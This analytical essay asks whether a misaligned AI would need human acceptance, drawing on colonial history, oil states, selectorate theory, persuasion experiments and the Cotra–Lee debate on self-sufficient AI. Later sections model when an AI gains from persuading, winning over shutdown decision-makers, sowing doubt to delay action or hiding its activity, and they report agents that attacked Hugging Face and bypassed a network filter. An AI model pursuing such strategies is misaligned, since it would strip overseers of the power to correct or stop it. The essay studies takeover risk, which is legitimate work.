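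Colonial governments often hid behind local rulers. The British governed much of Nigeria through chiefs, a system known as indirect rule. In the south-east, where many communities had no chiefs, officials appointed some. When a rumour spread in November 1929 that the government was about to tax women, tens of thousands of women besieged these chiefs, demanded that they resign, and attacked the native courts. Troops and police killed about fifty of them. The government then abolished the system of appointed chiefs in the region, but Nigeria remained a colony until 1960.

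The women had someone to blame, because indirect rule had given them a chief in every district. Their revolt removed the chiefs, but the colonial government that had appointed them stayed in place. The same danger would exist if a misaligned AI ruled through people. Voters might dismiss a minister who took all his advice from an AI, and his successor might then consult the same AI. A human who rules with AI is easier to identify, since he usually wants credit, so the lack of a visible ruler encourages acquiescence much more when the ruler is a misaligned AI.

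### A drift that nobody ordered

The American Association had owners and the British government had a Colonial Office, but some of AI's influence on people does not result from anyone's decision. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that language models make accounts of history more alike because they predict which words are likely to come next. Majority versions of events therefore crowd out minority ones without any political intent. The effect may grow as text from today's models enters the training data of later ones.

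Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether such unintended slants change readers' minds. They recruited 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Each person read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For some readers the model wrote simply as a historian and teacher, and for others it was instructed to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. Every version was factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

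| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no viewpoint requested | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal viewpoint | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative viewpoint | 3.36 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, written without any instruction to persuade, moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The effect is small, at a tenth of a point, and it was no longer statistically clear in any group when Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either. Still, the shift is of the same kind as the weak effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot, except that readers had no persuader to discover.

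A large bias is easier to notice than a small one. When xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to allow "politically incorrect" claims, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and people knew at once which company to blame. A lean of a tenth of a point would not provoke that reaction. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* argues that people can see and dispute Wikipedia's biases because humans edit it in the open, whereas an AI-written encyclopedia such as Grok's Grokipedia can shift its perspective without clear accountability.

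People may still resist a drift. The philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy in *On Violence* (1970) as "rule by Nobody", and she thought it made violence more attractive because it left people with nobody to argue with or complain to. Campaigners can also find a culprit for a harm that no one intended, as students did with climate change when they campaigned for universities to sell their shares in particular oil companies. But it took decades of argument to connect the harm with those companies, and a population might not have decades if an AI was nearing a point of no return. A drift therefore favours acquiescence mainly by delaying resistance.

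### What labels tell people

Governments have tried to make AI more visible by labelling it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) had already tested a similar label on 1,601 Americans. Participants read an AI-written argument about one of four lesser-known policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

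The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by about a tenth of a point compared with no label and about one point compared with the human label, but neither difference was statistically clear. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they were not ignoring the labels. The AI label called the model an expert, which may have cancelled out any distrust. The results reflect attitudes in 2024.

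In late July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in live conversations. It assigned 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. For a third group, the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to take and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot was identical for all three groups.

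| What people learned beforehand | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, with its purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label had little chance of working, because 98 to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The disclosure of intent gave them new information. Those who saw it argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They were not noticeably angrier, and anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. So the notice gave people someone to hold responsible, but not much of a grievance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, and they warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

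Disclosing intent requires someone who knows the intent and reports it honestly. Regulators could make a political campaign do this, but a dictator would not impose it on himself. GPT-4o's slant on history has no purpose to disclose, so the only accurate label for it would be the kind that changed nothing. If a misaligned AI had a purpose, its developers would not know what to disclose.

People can also get angry about covert persuasion when they learn of it from someone else. *How Far Did They Go?* analysed accounts that a University of Zurich team ran on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, and the researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. When the moderators told the users in April, many objected to the false identities and the profiling. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong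 on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The forum did not stop the experiment while it was running, but once users knew about it, they had a university to blame.

### Rule by comfort

Tocqueville also wrote the classic description of a power that people would not resist because it looked after them. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined despotism among citizens who were equal and fairly prosperous. Each would be busy with small pleasures, close to his family and friends, and a stranger to everyone else. A single power, which he called "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", would rule over them. It would be like a father's authority, except that it would try to keep people children instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would foresee their needs, manage their business and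 spare them "all the care of thinking". People would use their own will a little less each year until they lost the habit. They might still vote to choose their master, but they would then go back to being dependent.

Tocqueville's term for this is often translated as "mild" or "soft" despotism, and it fits a future of AI-made plenty better than any of the historical dictatorships do. It needs no propaganda and little fear. In Kuran's model, comfort would move people's private positions towards the government's, leaving no hidden opposition for a cascade to release. Someone whose private position had moved from 0.7 to 0.2 would join the opposition only after 80% of others had. Tocqueville thought that local government, voluntary associations and a free press protected people, because people who regularly run small affairs together keep the habit of acting. An assistant that took over a school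 board's paperwork might save its members' evenings but weaken that habit.

Mild despotism was a prediction, and no country has matched it closely. The nearest cases are the oil monarchies, which can pay for their citizens' comfort without taxing them much. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and saw only limited protests. Bahrain was also rich by regional standards, but a large share of its people rose up that February. Many belonged to the Shia majority, which the Sunni royal family kept out of much of the state, and they wanted political rights more than money. The government put down the uprising with help from Saudi troops.

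Gurr noticed something similar in richer countries. The people who protested against globalisation were mainly young and lived in advanced economies that benefited from it, while the poor of the global South protested less. Material comfort can leave people more time to care about status, fairness and who makes the decisions. According to *Relative Deprivation*, Marx expected workers to rebel even as their living standards improved, if those of capitalists seemed to rise faster. A few people who owned the AI systems behind everyone's comfort would be an obvious target for such resentment. Material plenty tends to encourage acquiescence, but it would do so less under a handful of visible owners than under a power that nobody envied.

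### Losing work to machines

In the opposite future, AI takes people's jobs and income before anyone has arranged to share the gains. Machines have provoked revolts before. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830, farm workers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks and broke threshing machines. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used farm advertisements in newspapers to identify which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were much more likely there. Unrest was also more likely where the soil suited wheat and threshing machines were therefore useful, which suggests that the machines were a cause.

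The rioters could see the machine and knew the farmer who had bought it. Unemployment with no such culprit can make people passive instead. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had lost their work when the textile factory closed. They had some reason to expect anger but found mostly apathy. People took less part in politics, and loans from the workers' library fell by about half even though people had far more free time. Job losses on this scale would give people a grievance, but hardship can make people give up as well as revolt.

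The evidence on jobs so far is modest and uneven. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers at the same firms. But Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on earnings or hours. A loss concentrated among people starting their careers affects relatively few workers, but in Gurr's terms their grievance is intense, because they trained for work they now find hard to get.

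People may feel deprived before they lose anything, since Gurr's definition concerns what they think they can get and keep. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. In another Pew survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Respondents sacrificed nothing by giving these opinions, and many of them use AI every week.

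Some opponents have acted on their views. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns against data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a data centre that residents feared would take too much water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, without city water.

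Present-day AI therefore meets the conditions for protest better than the argument about quiet acquiescence assumes. Its critics have grievances, people know the companies and executives by name, and councils can refuse to permit data centres. Opponents can see one another at public meetings, which makes their opposition common knowledge. All this makes it harder for humans to rule with AI unnoticed, at least while they need new data centres and local permits.

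Current public resistance to AI is less of an obstacle for a misaligned AI, because the complaints so far are about jobs, water, electricity bills and the conduct of companies. People could win on all of these issues and still hand more decisions each year to systems whose goals nobody had checked. An AI that wanted to avoid resistance would have reason to support cheaper electricity and help for unemployed graduates, and most people who are angry at AI companies today would agree with it.

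## Would an AI that needs little from humans need their acceptance?

Backing cheaper electricity to keep people quiet would take effort, so an AI would have reason to do it only if those people could give it something or take something away. A power can want people's acceptance, meaning their approval. It can also want their work, or want only that they do nothing to stop it.

A company that runs an oil pipeline under a farmer's field wants him not to interfere with the pipeline. He can hate the company as long as he doesn't dig up the pipe. The company gets work from its welders by paying them, whatever they think of their employer. It needs approval only from the voters and ministers who decide whether pipelines may cross farmland.

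To a ruler, acquiescence means that people don't interfere. An AI with its own power stations and robots to repair them would still need people not to cut its cables, but it wouldn't need their approval. They might leave the cables alone because they approved of the AI, because they didn't know which cables mattered, or because guards made the attempt hopeless.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, gives two reasons why an AI with its own goals might seek power over people. It could direct their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. People's approval would matter to such an AI only as a means to these ends. Bales adds that trade might work better than force. Countries often buy from each other when they could invade, because war is risky even for the stronger side, and people attacked by an AI could fight back with the AI systems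 they still controlled. An AI that hired people would get their work and give them a reason to leave it alone, and it wouldn't need much approval to do so, since people work for companies they dislike.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they depend on human work and thought to function. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

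A government that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to give soldiers' families some rights. Similarly, firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, the wages would stop, and firms would look for customers who still had money.

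A doctrine that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, because it needed living people to pass it on. Past rulers who managed beliefs all worked within this limit, because a state that ruined its own population also lost its workers and soldiers. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a doctrine could last however much it harmed its believers.

This can happen without anyone plotting against humanity. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals are doing so, and a ministry does the same because a foreign power might get ahead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence, and an extreme one in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. They also warn that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income,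 people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Pensions are some evidence against this argument. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Votes can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But retired people live among workers whom the state does need, and those workers pay for most of the pensions. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue once states no longer depend on workers, but to matter less, because politicians will depend on AI to draft laws and explain them. This is reasoning about incentives that has not yet been fully tested in any country, though states that live on oil are the nearest cases.

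### States that live on oil

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and so has less need to tax its own people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and allowed for its income, its religion, its region's history and how democratic it had been five years earlier. By his estimate, relying on oil exports as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money mostly goes to them instead of to the state.

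Ross then looked for the reasons. People who pay little tax may demand less say in government. A government with oil money can also buy support, crowd out independent organisations, or spend more on its army and police. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he added taxes to his calculation, by 7% when he added government spending, and by 6% when he added military spending. Each explanation has some support, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

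Oil also did more damage in poor countries. Ross estimated that a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

He mainly compared countries with each other, and he acknowledged in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically clear effect when he used a method that essentially compares each country with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this second comparison over a much longer period. They followed ten major exporters, some from the early nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic after it came to depend on oil or minerals. They also compared exporters with similar countries that had no such wealth. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, were both poor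 and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917, so Colombia gives some idea of how Venezuela would have developed without oil. Haber and Menaldo found that dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on democracy in either direction.

They had to leave out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were already major producers when they became independent. This is a significant gap, because the theory came from scholars of the Middle East and fits the Gulf monarchies best. But there are exceptions elsewhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. According to Haber and Menaldo's summary, he argues that where wealth is very unequal, oil makes the rich less likely to resist democracy. Presumably they worry less that a democratic government with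 oil money will tax them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, expect AI to affect states much as oil is thought to. Once AI replaces human workers, they argue, states and companies will lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people. They recognise that some oil states have treated their people far better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries that earned similar amounts per person from natural resources. Deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

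Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970, during an armed rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and he spent heavily on roads, schools and clinics while his army fought the rebels. He needed Omanis not to join the rebellion, though he had little need for their taxes. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people can still get something from a ruler who doesn't need their work, as long as they can interfere. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, because a state could use it to detect nearly every threat early. Such a state would prevent interference through surveillance, so it would have less reason to pay for clinics or propaganda.

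An economy that needs few workers can still be vulnerable if those workers strike. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's output by more than half. This took away most of the Shah's income a few months before he fell. An AI that depended on a handful of chip factories might be similarly vulnerable to the people who work in them.

### How few supporters can a ruler manage with?

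*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, gives a more general account of whose support a ruler needs, called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader has to keep. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be a million party members and the winning coalition 500 generals and officials.

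Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he depends on 500 people, he can give each of them $2 million. If he depends on 20 million voters, he can give each of them only $50, so he will probably win more support by building hospitals that everyone can use. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will enrich insiders and leaders with large ones will provide public services. The 500 insiders also have a strong reason to stay loyal, because if a rival took over and picked his own 500 at random from the million party members, each insider would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being chosen.

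Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that much of the statistical support for the theory weakened when they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. The theory also treats support as something a leader buys, so it explains little about followers who believe in him. But if it is even roughly right, many past rulers did not need most people's approval, as long as those people did not back a rival.

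AI could shrink a human ruler's coalition further, to the few people who could change the machines that enforced his orders. A misaligned AI's coalition would at first be the people who could shut it down or retrain it. If the AI came to control its own factories, power supply and defences, that coalition could shrink to nobody.

### How many people would an AI need?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for when AI would stop needing human work. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first, it might make its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the chips it already has. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build and power data centres, using robots that it also had to repair.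 Being clever enough to do this would not be sufficient, because somebody would first have to put the AI in charge of the mines and factories.

Cotra chose this test because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She thinks an AI could take over well before that point, keep control while still depending on people for physical work, and deceive or threaten them into helping it become self-sufficient. She estimates that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

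Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagreed with Cotra online, and the two later debated the question in the magazine *Asterisk*. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they agree that tens of millions of people are probably needed to sustain today's AI systems, but disagree about how fast that number will fall.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
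| When will AI be self-sufficient? | Probably within 10 years | Median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 and a 10–20% chance of never |
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Mainly their software | Also their hands, cost, durability and repair |
| Can AI replace the know-how of factory workers? | Yes, through training and trial and error | Possibly, but some of it is in no textbook |
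| How many people might a mostly automated AI economy need? | Perhaps only thousands | Probably tens of millions |

Lee's doubts come from writing about robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched a Starship delivery robot carry lunches around a university campus. It was a simple box on wheels, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He suspects repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. A humanoid robot would be much harder to build, because human hands can feel how hard they are gripping, and a human body can keep working for decades.

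Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on that knowledge because it would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat like bacteria. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but he still thinks it could take decades.

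Even before an AI could do without people entirely, it would matter how many it still needed. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and keep a person for the rest. An AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile would then still need someone at that mine, as well as loggers, cable repairers and many others across the world. Cotra thinks that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough of them through coercion or among volunteers. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in the newsletter *Import AI 462* that progress towards self-sufficient AI therefore also measures how much bargaining power people are losing.

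Lee's account gives people more bargaining power, but an AI could need tens of millions of workers without needing their approval. Chilean miners already dig copper that ends up in data centres, whether or not they approve of AI. They work because they need the wage, like the workers Abercrombie, Hill and Turner described. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes they would refuse. Their work would give them power over the AI only if enough of them refused together.

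### When would acceptance be worth the cost?

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. An AI has reason to seek people's acceptance when

D + rL > C

- D is the value of the human work at stake, meaning the work people would withdraw if they did not accept the AI's power.
- r is the chance that people would successfully interfere with the AI, for example by shutting it down.
- L is what the AI would lose if they did.
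- C is the cost of persuading them, including the risk that they catch it trying.

The left side is what the AI could lose by not persuading anyone. D excludes work that people would do for the wage without being persuaded, so it could be small even if an AI depended on millions of workers. The inequality also assumes that persuasion removes all of the danger, which likely overstates the benefit of persuasion.

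Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI at first relies heavily on people who might stop working for it, and that they have a 30% chance of shutting it down. Later, robots do nearly all the work and that chance falls to 0.1%.

| Stage | D | r | L | D + rL | C | Is persuasion worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | Yes |
| Late | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | No |
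| Late, with cheap persuasion | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Early on, the AI would gain eight times what it puts into persuasion, and three-quarters of that gain would come from avoiding interference. Even if persuasion removed only an eighth of the danger, the AI would gain as much as it put in. Later, it would have almost nothing to gain from persuasion, because people could neither stop it nor deprive it of much.

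An AI therefore needs acceptance most while people still run the power stations and can switch it off, so it has to seek acceptance when it has the least influence over what people hear. Bales describes a similar "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI is strong enough to gain power over people but still weak enough to benefit from their labour or fear their resistance. He allows that the zone may not exist, since an AI able to control humanity might already be too capable to need anything from people. If Lee is right about robots, though, the early stage could last for decades, with an AI that is excellent at persuasion but still needs people to repair its machines.

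The result also depends on L staying the same. An AI with far more to lose might still worry about a tiny chance of interference. With r at 0.001 and persuasion costing 50, it would again have reason to persuade people once L rose above 49,000. Bales similarly argues that an AI whose goals cover long periods and large parts of the world might treat even minor human interference as a threat, because it would always want a little more certainty. But it could respond in ways other than persuasion, and Bales's example is repression.

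An AI might keep persuading people in the late stage because doing so had come to take little effort. Unlike a political campaign, an AI that already answered everyone's questions would have their attention without having to win it. Stopping might even be risky, since people could wonder why the assistant they relied on no longer reassured them. In the bottom row of the table, where C is 1, persuasion is worthwhile although the AI gains almost nothing from it. People who lived under such an AI could not conclude from its friendly messages that it still needed them.

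A human who ruled through AI might also want approval for its own sake, which the inequality leaves out. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, had large gas revenues and little need for his citizens' taxes. He still put up a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and he made people study his book, the *Ruhnama*, even to get a driving licence. He would probably have wanted this admiration even if machines had done all his citizens' work. A misaligned AI may not want approval for its own sake, so its belief management is more likely than a human ruler's to stop when it is no longer useful.

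### Can people still interfere?

In 2026, two AI companies paused some training of their most advanced systems. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

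On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Companies could therefore still stop a training run, so r was well above the late-stage figure of 0.001. The pauses are weaker evidence about an AI that had prepared for a shutdown, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or winning over the managers who would order it. Also, in the July case, OpenAI acted only after the attack. People can interfere only with what they notice, so an AI that knew this would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

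The pauses were also expensive for companies in a race with each other, which limits how long such pauses can last. Company managers, not voters or governments, ordered them.

### Persuading a few people, or playing for time

The inequality treats people as a single group, but a few of them may hold most of the power to interfere. Suppose that in the early stage the AI could win over the managers, auditors and officials who can shut it down, and that this cut r from 0.3 to 0.03. The AI would reduce its expected loss by 270 at a cost of only 2.

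The AI might still want to persuade everyone else, because the remaining danger would be 100 + 0.03 × 1,000, or 130, against a cost of 50. But if wages kept nearly everyone at work, so that D was only 10, the remaining danger would be 40, and persuading the public would no longer be worth the cost. So whether a whole population's acceptance matters depends on whether people would refuse to work for an AI they did not accept.

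Public opinion still affects key people, however. Company managers read the news and answer to shareholders, and officials answer to voters. In Leipzig in 1989, the size of the crowd was one reason officials hesitated. If the public turned strongly against AI, officials whom the AI had persuaded might lose their jobs or change their minds. An AI that persuaded only key people would be betting that it would no longer need them by then.

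An AI might also need only to delay people. If r fell from 0.3 to 0.001 over five years, the AI would only have to keep people from acting during those years, whatever they believed about it. Delay worked well for the tobacco industry. An executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and the companies profited for decades without having to convince most people that smoking was safe. An AI could similarly ask for another study of whether it was dangerous, or draw attention to a more urgent problem.

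Delay may be the better choice even when persuasion would be worthwhile. If concealment reduced the AI's gain by 20 and worked as well as persuasion, its net gain in the early stage would be 380 instead of 350. But concealment can fail all at once, and people who discover it may be angrier than if they had known from the start. People who sincerely approve of a power might forgive it for a scandal. Acceptance can fade too, though. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect wore off within months. An AI that relied on belief would have to keep renewing it, at least among adults.

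Both objections count against the idea that an AI would need to win over a whole population and support Kokotajlo's point that people can lose control without accepting AI rule.

### An AI that values consent

An AI might also care whether people consented, even if it had nothing to gain from them. Bales accepts that training could give AI systems some respect for humans or rules against harming them, but he sets these possibilities aside for the sake of his argument. Developers are trying to instill such values, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution.

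If an AI valued human consent for its own sake, the inequality would gain a term, V, and the AI would seek acceptance when D + rL + V > C. In the late stage, with C at 50, V would have to be greater than 48. An AI that cared that much would go on seeking people's agreement long after it could have ignored them. A misaligned AI could have such a value, because some of its goals could be ones its developers intended even if others were not.

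This would protect people only if the AI valued freely given consent. If it only wanted them to say yes, a high V would make manipulation more likely, because manipulation could be the easiest way to get a yes. Training could easily produce an AI that only wants a yes, since developers can count approvals much more easily than they can check the reasons for them. An AI that wanted free consent would have to give people the best reasons to refuse and leave them able to switch it off, even if that made refusal more likely.
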